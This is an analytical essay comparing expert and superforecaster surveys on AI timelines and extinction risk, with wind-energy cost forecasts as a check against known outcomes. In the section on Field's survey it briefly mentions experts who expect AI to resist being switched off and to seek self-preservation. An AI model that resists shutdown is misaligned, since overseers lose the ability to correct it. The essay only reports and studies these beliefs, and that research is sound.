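The AI Impacts surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date at which the combined forecast reaches 50% has moved nearly two decades closer since 2016:

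| Survey | Researchers invited | Responses | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two venues | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 after screening | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave a wait of 37 years, to 2059. Better data cleaning and small changes to the code later moved the date to 2060. The wait shortened from 45 years in 2016 to about 38 in 2022, even though the forecast dates are almost identical.

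The wider choice of venues in 2023 probably did not cause the 13-year drop, because respondents from the original two venues held much the same views as the full sample. We can also put an upper limit on the effect of other changes in the sample, even without knowing its makeup. Grace and colleagues report that people with a first degree from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these people to consisting entirely of them, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

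The answer format does not explain the drop either. In 2023, even the format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years originally reported for 2022. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Other answers barely changed. The average probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. In a version of the question about losing control of AI, it went from 20.5% to 19.4%. If a very different type of researcher had answered in 2023, these averages would probably have moved too. This is only indirect evidence, because the effects of a new mix of respondents and a real change of opinion could have cancelled each other out. But together with the other checks, it suggests that most of the 13-year shift was a change of opinion about when such machines would arrive.

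That change was uneven. The dates for 32 more specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Respondents may have changed their minds more about what would follow those tasks than about the tasks themselves.

The five-year move between 2023 and December 2024 is harder to interpret. AI Impacts invited researchers from the same six venues, but the share of addresses that responded fell from about 14% to 10%. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts received 2,052 responses to the latest survey and removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake. If the 2023 analysis included a similar proportion of such people, removing them from the latest survey could have moved the date. But to account for all five years, they would have needed to give dates about 22 years later than everyone else.

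The fall in responses matters more for the extinction question, where the median rose from 5% to 10%. A reader commenting beneath Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who see little danger may never open the invitation. Suppose that of every 1,000 people invited in 2023, 140 answered, and 60 of them put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose that a year later only 100 answered, and 51 of them put it that high. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if 15% of the more worried respondents and 39% of the less worried ones stopped answering.

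There is no evidence that this happened. The rise in the median is also less dramatic than it looks. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and 51% of respondents to the latest survey answered 10% or more across all three versions of the question, so the median had only just reached 10%. Answers about other concerns hardly changed. The share who saw false information as a substantial or extreme concern went from 86% to 83%, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research went from 70% to 72%.

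A different composition effect may hide part of the change, because the latest sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical that AI could cause explosive growth by speeding up its own development. If this difference holds more widely, a sample with a smaller share of company researchers than before will give later dates, and the move to 2042 would understate how far opinion had shifted.

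The 2022 survey can still be a good record of opinion in 2022, but its date of 2060 is a weaker forecast because the 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a year of rapid progress. The size of the revision is also a reason for caution about the newer dates, since events could move the answers by a decade again and the latest answers are already almost two years old.

### The Harvard audience

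The decomposition works poorly when one survey consists entirely of a type of person the other hardly includes, as with Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard. Before the talk, that audience's average estimate was about 34 points above that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

Kestin and Soares could not separate the five likely causes they listed, but other results give a rough idea of how much some of them could explain.

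The passage of time probably explains little of the gap. The average among AI researchers rose by only 2.1 points between 2023 and the end of 2024. Opinion would have had to change much faster over the next 15 months to explain most of the gap.

Converting the audience's answer bands into numbers cannot explain the gap either. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, and no band was wider than 20 points, so this could have raised the average by at most 10 points. The choice of bands may also have influenced people's answers. Five of the seven options were above 20%, whereas the 2021 list had many low options. Only an experiment with both formats could measure that effect.

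The 25 people in the audience from academia did not give significantly different answers from the 64 outside it, and people who already knew a lot about the topic started with much the same estimates as newcomers. Reweighting the audience to resemble AI researchers in these respects would therefore change its average very little.

The remaining factor is that everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger. Reweighting cannot remove the effect of this choice without a comparison group that had not made it. The linking question about global priorities also suggests such an effect, since the audience agreed with that question far more often than Harvard undergraduates had.

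No one has tested how telling the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded affected their answers. Someone might give extinction a 50% chance if nobody restrains AI companies, but 15% overall because they think governments will probably step in. If many attendees thought this way, part of the gap comes from that assumption rather than from disagreement about the risk.

The second poll shows how much a single event can move opinion. After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the same 89 people's answers averaged 56.9%, six points higher than before. That is three times the change in AI researchers' average between 2023 and 2024. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answers and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to draw a conclusion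 about experts.

The Harvard result says a good deal about who attends such talks. As evidence against the researchers' median of 5%, it has little weight.

### Experts and superforecasters after months of discussion

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters answered identically worded questions over the same period. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of their own type, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

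The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Press reports sometimes give only one of these figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put the chance near 3%, without saying whose estimate this was. A team that compared its own estimate of 0.5% with the 3% figure would find a sixfold disagreement, although its result would be close to the superforecasters'.

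The Forecasting Research Institute reported that months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, even though participants had exchanged thousands of forecasts and had a financial reason to persuade one another. This makes it less likely that the groups disagreed simply because they had not heard each other's arguments. Participants may still have skimmed arguments on unfamiliar subjects, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pathogens and other risks.

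Differences in the groups' makeup could still account for part of the gap. The share who had attended an effective altruism meetup was about 33 percentage points higher among the experts. Suppose the groups' averages differed by 2.6 points, as their medians did. For attendance to explain the whole gap, attendees' answers would have to be about 8 points higher on average than non-attendees' (2.6 / 0.33). That is a large difference when the median expert answered 3%, but a minority with very high estimates could produce it. The organisers could check this with the individual answers.

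Even if attendance explained the gap, that would not show which group was right. People may worry about extinction because they joined a community that worries about it, or they may have joined because they studied the risk and found it serious. The composition effect would be the same in both cases.

The tournament is therefore strong evidence against the claim that well-informed people agree on the risk of extinction from AI, but weaker evidence against any particular figure. A reader can still accept the 3% out of trust in subject knowledge, or the 0.38% out of trust in a general forecasting record, but needs a reason for that choice that does not depend on liking the answer.

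### Different beliefs behind the probabilities

A gap between two groups can be useful if it leads to the beliefs that cause it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such beliefs among 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average answers varied with their work:

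| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

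The answers tended to cluster. Experts who regarded AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others expected AI to become an agent that is hard to control and has a drive to preserve itself. A survey that collected only probability estimates would show that these experts disagree, but not that they have different kinds of AI in mind.

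Field's figures also show that the mix of respondents can affect some conclusions more than others. A panel of 70% safety researchers and 30% academics would give the statement that risks are overstated an average score of 2.08, which is clear disagreement. With 20% safety researchers and 80% academics, the average would be 2.93, close to neutral. Both panels would agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with averages of 4.48 and 4.10.

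Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety ideas explains part of the disagreement. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means of achieving them, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. If they are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments, their disagreement is weaker evidence against the safety researchers' view.

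The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialist terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a standard way of describing how models learn. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than others with the harder of these terms, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less about how AI works.

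The sample is also too small to settle the matter. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Only around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their shared training could explain why their answers are so similar. In the tournament, months of exposure to the experts' reasons did not persuade the superforecasters, which suggests that familiarity alone does not remove the disagreement.

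A second survey could build on Field's approach by asking for the beliefs behind each probability. If underwriters gave a lower probability only because they thought people could always turn AI off, the team would know to examine that belief. Engineers can test whether particular systems resist being switched off, even though nobody can directly test a 5% chance of extinction.

### Rules for conflicting sources

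Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when a gap remains after a team has accounted for the mix, the wording and the date. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, describes a worry that Jacob Stegenga raised in 2012. Stegenga accepted that using several methods may help when they agree, but he argued that in practice they often do not. If so, the advice to triangulate is least useful when researchers most need it.

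The worry is justified for surveys, but easy to overstate. In the worked example, results of 24% and 11.6% become 24% and 20.6% once both surveys have the same mix of respondents, so most of the gap came from surveying different populations. The tournament's gap is a better example of Stegenga's problem, because it remained even though participants answered identical questions and discussed them at length.

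Heesen and colleagues would settle a conflict between methods by voting, breaking ties at random. Trpin objects to the random choice. He proposes that in a tie the scholar suspend judgement and look for more evidence, or for a reason to trust one method over another.

His example uses three methods and three possible answers, one of them true. One method is always right and the other two guess, but the scholar doesn't know which is which. This table gives the results per 27 cases, scoring +1 for a true answer, −1 for a false one and 0 for no answer:

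| Rule | True | False | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one method at random | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Vote, and choose at random in a tie | 17 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Vote, and suspend judgement in a tie | 15 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Choosing at random in a tie gives two more true answers and four more false ones than suspending judgement. Here, voting finds the truth more often than a single method only because of those random choices. Trpin prefers to give up some true answers in return for fewer false ones, partly because other scientists and the public lose trust in science when it produces too many false results.

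His rule does better than choosing between the methods at random whenever having no answer is worth at least the midpoint between a true answer and a false one. Often it does better even when having no answer is worth less than that, because a random choice is usually wrong when there are many possible answers. In the earlier example with four income brackets, choosing at random between two methods that disagreed gave only a 30% chance of being correct. On the same scoring, that choice is worth −0.4 on average, so silence is better unless it is worth less than that, as it may be for someone who has to act immediately.

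Trpin shows that his rule does better than the alternatives he considers, but following it can still mean accepting an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. In the same example, the two methods were right only 43% of the time even when they agreed, so accepting their shared answer would score −0.14 on average, and staying silent would again be better.

With only two sources, the earlier elicitation and the new survey, every disagreement is a tie. Heesen and colleagues' rule then amounts to picking one of the two answers at random, and Trpin's rule amounts to drawing no conclusion. Both rules assume that the scholar has no reason to prefer either source. A flaw in the wording of one survey, or important news that broke between the two, would be such a reason.

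Trpin acknowledges that probabilities create a further difficulty. Two surveys will almost never give exactly the same figure, so under a strict version of his rule a team would suspend judgement nearly every time. He mentions grouping precise answers into broader categories as one remedy. An equivalence margin or a threshold does this. With a threshold of 10%, for example, estimates of 24% and 11.6% count as agreeing because both exceed it.

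Another option is to accept that one of the tied answers is right without choosing between them. Trpin is wary of this because a statement that covers every possible answer is always true and therefore uninformative. He allows that it can work when the answers are close together, as when a family's economic position is either low or very low. A range from 11.6% to 24% may be narrow enough to be useful. The ends of a range from 0.38% to 3% differ by a factor of about eight, even though they are less than three percentage points apart.

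A team whose survey contradicts an earlier one should publish both figures, even if it suspends judgement about the true figure. Trpin warns that if researchers leave inconclusive results unpublished, later reviews of the evidence will be biased. The team should also publish the averages for each type of respondent, so that others can work out how much of the gap comes from a different mix of respondents.

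Disagreement between two estimates doesn't have to delay a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%, so a company doesn't need to know whether 24% or 11.6% is closer to the truth. If the estimates were 3% and 0.38%, the decision would depend on which one the company believed, and more research on the reasons for the gap might be worth paying for.

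## How agreement and disagreement fared once outcomes were known

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but researchers can check forecasts of wind-power costs or AI test scores after a few years. These few cases give some idea of whether groups or methods that agreed were also right, though none concerns a catastrophe.

### Wind costs forecast in 2015 and again in 2020

In 2015, researchers asked 163 wind-energy experts what wind power would cost up to 2050. Five years later, they asked 140 experts similar questions. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compare the two panels' forecasts with each other and with how costs changed between the surveys.

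Both online surveys covered turbines on land (onshore), offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and floating offshore turbines. The experts estimated the levelized cost of energy, which is the lowest price per megawatt-hour at which a project can cover its costs, repay its lenders, pay tax and give investors the return they expect. For each future year, they gave three figures for a typical project:

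- a low cost, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be lower still (the 10th percentile);
- a median cost, with equal chances of a higher or lower figure (the 50th percentile);
- a high cost, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be higher (the 90th percentile).

The researchers told the experts to ignore differences between individual projects and changes in the wider economy, such as the price of steel. The two surveys differed in several ways:

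| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 34% | 22% |
| Respondents the researchers considered leading experts | 22 | 55 |
| Starting cost | 2014, already filled in | 2019, supplied by each respondent |
| Years forecast | 2020, 2030, 2050 | 2025, 2035, 2050 |

In 2015, respondents could change the starting cost given on the form, but most left it alone, perhaps because they agreed with it or wanted to save time. Wiser and colleagues suspected that this figure had also anchored the respondents' forecasts, so in 2020 they required each expert to supply one. Neither survey asked for a starting cost for floating turbines, because few commercial projects existed. The new format was probably better, but it meant that the two surveys being compared used different methods.

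Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28% to 36% and offshore costs by 28% to 49%, depending on the published estimate. In 2015, the median expert had expected much smaller falls, even in the low-cost scenario.

Costs should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure one time in ten, so one miss does not prove that the experts were overconfident. The 163 respondents were all forecasting the same few outcomes, so their answers do not count as 163 separate tests. If onshore and offshore costs were independent, both would fall below well-calibrated low figures one time in 100. They have many causes in common, so the chance was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Wiser and colleagues treat the result as further evidence that experts understate uncertainty.

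The economic changes that the experts had to ignore account for little of the error, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues find the rest hard to explain. They suggest that the experts may have underestimated the effect of auctions, which often replaced fixed payments and made developers compete on price. They also point to the industrialisation of offshore wind and to turbines that grew faster than expected. The 2015 panel correctly named turbine size as the most important cause of lower costs, but it expected typical European offshore turbines to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. By 2019 they had reached 7.0, 47% of the expected growth in 31% of the time.

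A team that wanted to check the onshore forecasts in 2015 could have compared them with a learning curve, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the world's total wind capacity doubles. If that percentage is *L*, then after *d* doublings:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *L*)^*d*

Historically, *L*, the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of capacity, had been 10% to 20% for onshore wind, and the experts' median forecasts matched it. Their answers were also within the range of other published forecasts, though somewhat more optimistic than most. This agreement would have suggested that the conclusion was robust, but between 2014 and 2019 *L* turned out to be 35% to 46%. Those figures imply that capacity grew by about two thirds, or roughly three quarters of a doubling. At the historical rates, that much growth would have lowered costs by only 7% to 16%.

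The learning curve therefore did no better than the experts, and according to Wiser and colleagues, neither did the engineering studies of the time. Forecasts from experts and learning curves were both based on the industry's past, when auctions were less common, and both may have been wrong partly because they underestimated the effect of competition.

Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation disagreed about offshore wind. Some studies showed that offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts predicted a fall and, although they badly underestimated its size, they were closer than the trend. Someone who trusted only conclusions that both methods supported would have had more confidence in the onshore forecasts and might have dismissed the experts' useful judgement about offshore wind.

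### What the second wind panel changed

In their median scenario, the 2020 experts expected costs to fall by another 37% to 49% by 2050, depending on the type of turbine, and in their low-cost scenario by 54% to 64%. The 2015 panel had expected roughly similar percentage reductions, but from a much higher starting point. In dollars, the 2020 panel's median forecasts for 2050 were lower than the 2015 panel's by 43% for onshore wind, 54% for fixed offshore turbines and 45% for floating ones.

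Whether the panels agreed therefore depends on whether their forecasts are compared as percentage changes or as prices. Suppose both expected a 40% fall by 2050, one from $80 per megawatt-hour and the other from $45. An equivalence test on the percentages would show perfect agreement, but the forecast prices would be $48 and $27, a large difference for someone choosing between wind and gas.

The two panels probably had members in common, because the researchers began with the 2015 list, removed many people who had retired or left the industry, and added a large number of new names. They compared the medians of the whole panels rather than the two answers of people who took part twice, so their comparison does not show how much individuals changed their minds. Since actual costs had fallen, the forecasts are much more likely to have dropped mainly because opinions changed than because the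 respondents did. Like the panel in Ono and Wedemeyer's repeat of a Delphi study after 18 years, the 2020 experts had seen some of the outcomes, so their lower forecasts are a correction of the earlier ones rather than an independent second opinion on the same evidence.

Like the first panel, the second had few estimates for Asia, even though wind power was expanding quickly there and the researchers tried to recruit more people from the region. Of the 97 experts who answered about onshore wind in 2020, only 6 gave estimates for Asia, while 85 gave them for North America or Europe.

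For offshore wind, the 2015 experts whose forecasts proved more accurate tended to be those the researchers had identified beforehand as leading experts. For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know about whole wind farms or markets instead of single components, and about several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference to accuracy. The more accurate experts had also given lower cost estimates and left a wider gap between their low and median figures.

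This is weak evidence of lasting skill, because when costs fall faster than nearly everyone expected, the optimists score best whether they had good reasons or were just optimistic by temperament. In 2020, the leading experts expected only slightly larger reductions than the full panel, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison shows how hard it is to guess the direction of a panel's bias. Wiser and colleagues found that the wind experts had been too pessimistic about wind energy, and several earlier studies had found the same bias in solar forecasts. Before the outcomes were known, a critic might have worried that people who work in wind energy would be too hopeful about it. If the researchers had added sceptics in 2015 to correct for that, they would probably have made the forecasts worse.

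The 2020 forecasts agree with those from other methods much as the 2015 ones did. The expected fall in onshore costs implies an *L* of about 13%, well within the historical range, and the offshore forecasts for 2030 and later are close to those of most energy agencies and consultancies. Wiser and colleagues still defend expert elicitation because the alternatives performed no better and rarely give probabilities. They advise energy modelers to use a range of costs instead of a single figure, and caution that five years is too short to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

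### Experts and superforecasters on 38 questions

Specialists answered both wind surveys, whereas the 2022 tournament also included superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows six results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. The percentages for the AI questions are the probabilities that each group had given to the result that occurred, and the figures for the climate questions are median forecasts.

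| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | Occurred |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | Occurred |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | Occurred |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Occurred |
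| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected more technological progress on all six questions. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similar overall accuracy therefore does not mean that a team can substitute one group for the other on a particular subject.

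On each of these questions, both groups also erred in the same direction. For hydrogen, their medians were a dollar apart, but the true cost was three dollars above the higher median. A team that reported "$3.50 to $4.50" to reflect both opinions would still have missed the outcome.

The four AI results favor the experts over the superforecasters, but together they may amount to little more than one test, because all of them reflect the rapid improvement of language models in the same three years. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, this would mean that the experts' forecasts fit events about 65 times better.

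Members of the public who had answered the same questions were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median tournament participant, so some expertise or forecasting skill clearly helped. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about another standard deviation.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Trends had predicted wind costs poorly after 2014, but they did better here, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

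### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The institute's monthly panel, which began in 2025, asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. In April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional (at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

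The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

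Three years is a small gap for a forecast of this length, but the agreement is little evidence that either date is right. On questions that researchers can already check, groups on this panel have agreed on forecasts that were too cautious. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes this measure. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

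An earlier round, in late 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest ones in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. That remark is about test scores, and the institute made it before asking about AGI. A reader commented on the post that the 33% was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems give only a rough measure of how much AI had improved.

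The institute also found that experts and superforecasters who made similar forecasts often had very different reasons. Some attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble, for example, and others to growing revenue from AI. The outcome may support one explanation much better than the other, even though the forecasts agreed.

The panel's experts and superforecasters have moved closer together. In 2025, and again nine months later, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved further. Both groups may have been learning from the same events. But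 nobody can score the answers before 2040, so the movement alone does not show that either group has become more accurate.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but were still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

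Todd selected the forecasts himself rather than scoring them systematically, and some of their deadlines had not yet passed. Including those forecasts favours his conclusion, because by October a forecast for December can be proved too low but not too high. He also gives 53% as the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, whereas the institute reported 33%, though both figures exceed the forecasts for 2026.

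Forecasters were right about the economy. According to Todd, most expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. They also agreed about the technology, but those expectations were too low, so agreement alone did not show whether a forecast would be right.

### From near-term scores to distant catastrophes

The institute checked whether the better near-term forecasters in the 2022 tournament held a distinctive view of long-term risk. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero. The scores so far give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more, but with 38 questions, some of them on closely related subjects, the analysis could have missed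 a modest relationship.

One difficulty is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly quickly. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but in 2022 the end of the century was nearly 100 times as far away as 300 days.

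The outcomes of rare events also provide very little evidence about who forecasts them well. The two groups' median probabilities for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. Suppose one person gave each of many unrelated disasters a 3% chance, and another gave each a 0.38% chance. Each disaster that didn't happen would favour the second person by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. It would take about 112 of these in a row to favour the second person by 20 to 1. Extinction provides only one test, and no one could score the forecasts if it happened.

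Forecasters can even do well on near-term questions by following a bad habit. Predicting that nothing will change worked well in the tournament, but the same rule would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero. Someone who follows it will have an excellent record until the first exception. The wind forecasts failed at such a point, when the industry changed in a way that one would not have expected from its history.

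Forecasting skill may also depend on the kind of question. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the institute in which earlier systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People may transfer their skill more easily, but the result is still a reason not to assume that forecasters who do well on one type of question will do well on every other type. This matters here because many estimates of catastrophic risk depend on a chain of such conditions.

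For example, a superforecaster might think that very capable AI has a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 0.95% chance of causing extinction if it does. Multiplying these gives 0.38%, the group's median. After seeing how quickly AI improved, the superforecaster might double the first figure to 80%, but the overall estimate would rise only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Test scores can correct forecasts of AI's capabilities, but they barely change the estimated chance that very capable AI would cause extinction.

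Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and near-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. A later project with 22 participants tried to find better stand-ins. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. According to Hadshar, the participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. Such questions connect near-term events to long-term beliefs more directly than a general accuracy score does, though the connection still depends on the participants' own judgement.

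The next set of tournament questions will also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The two groups agreed on another question, both predicting about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.
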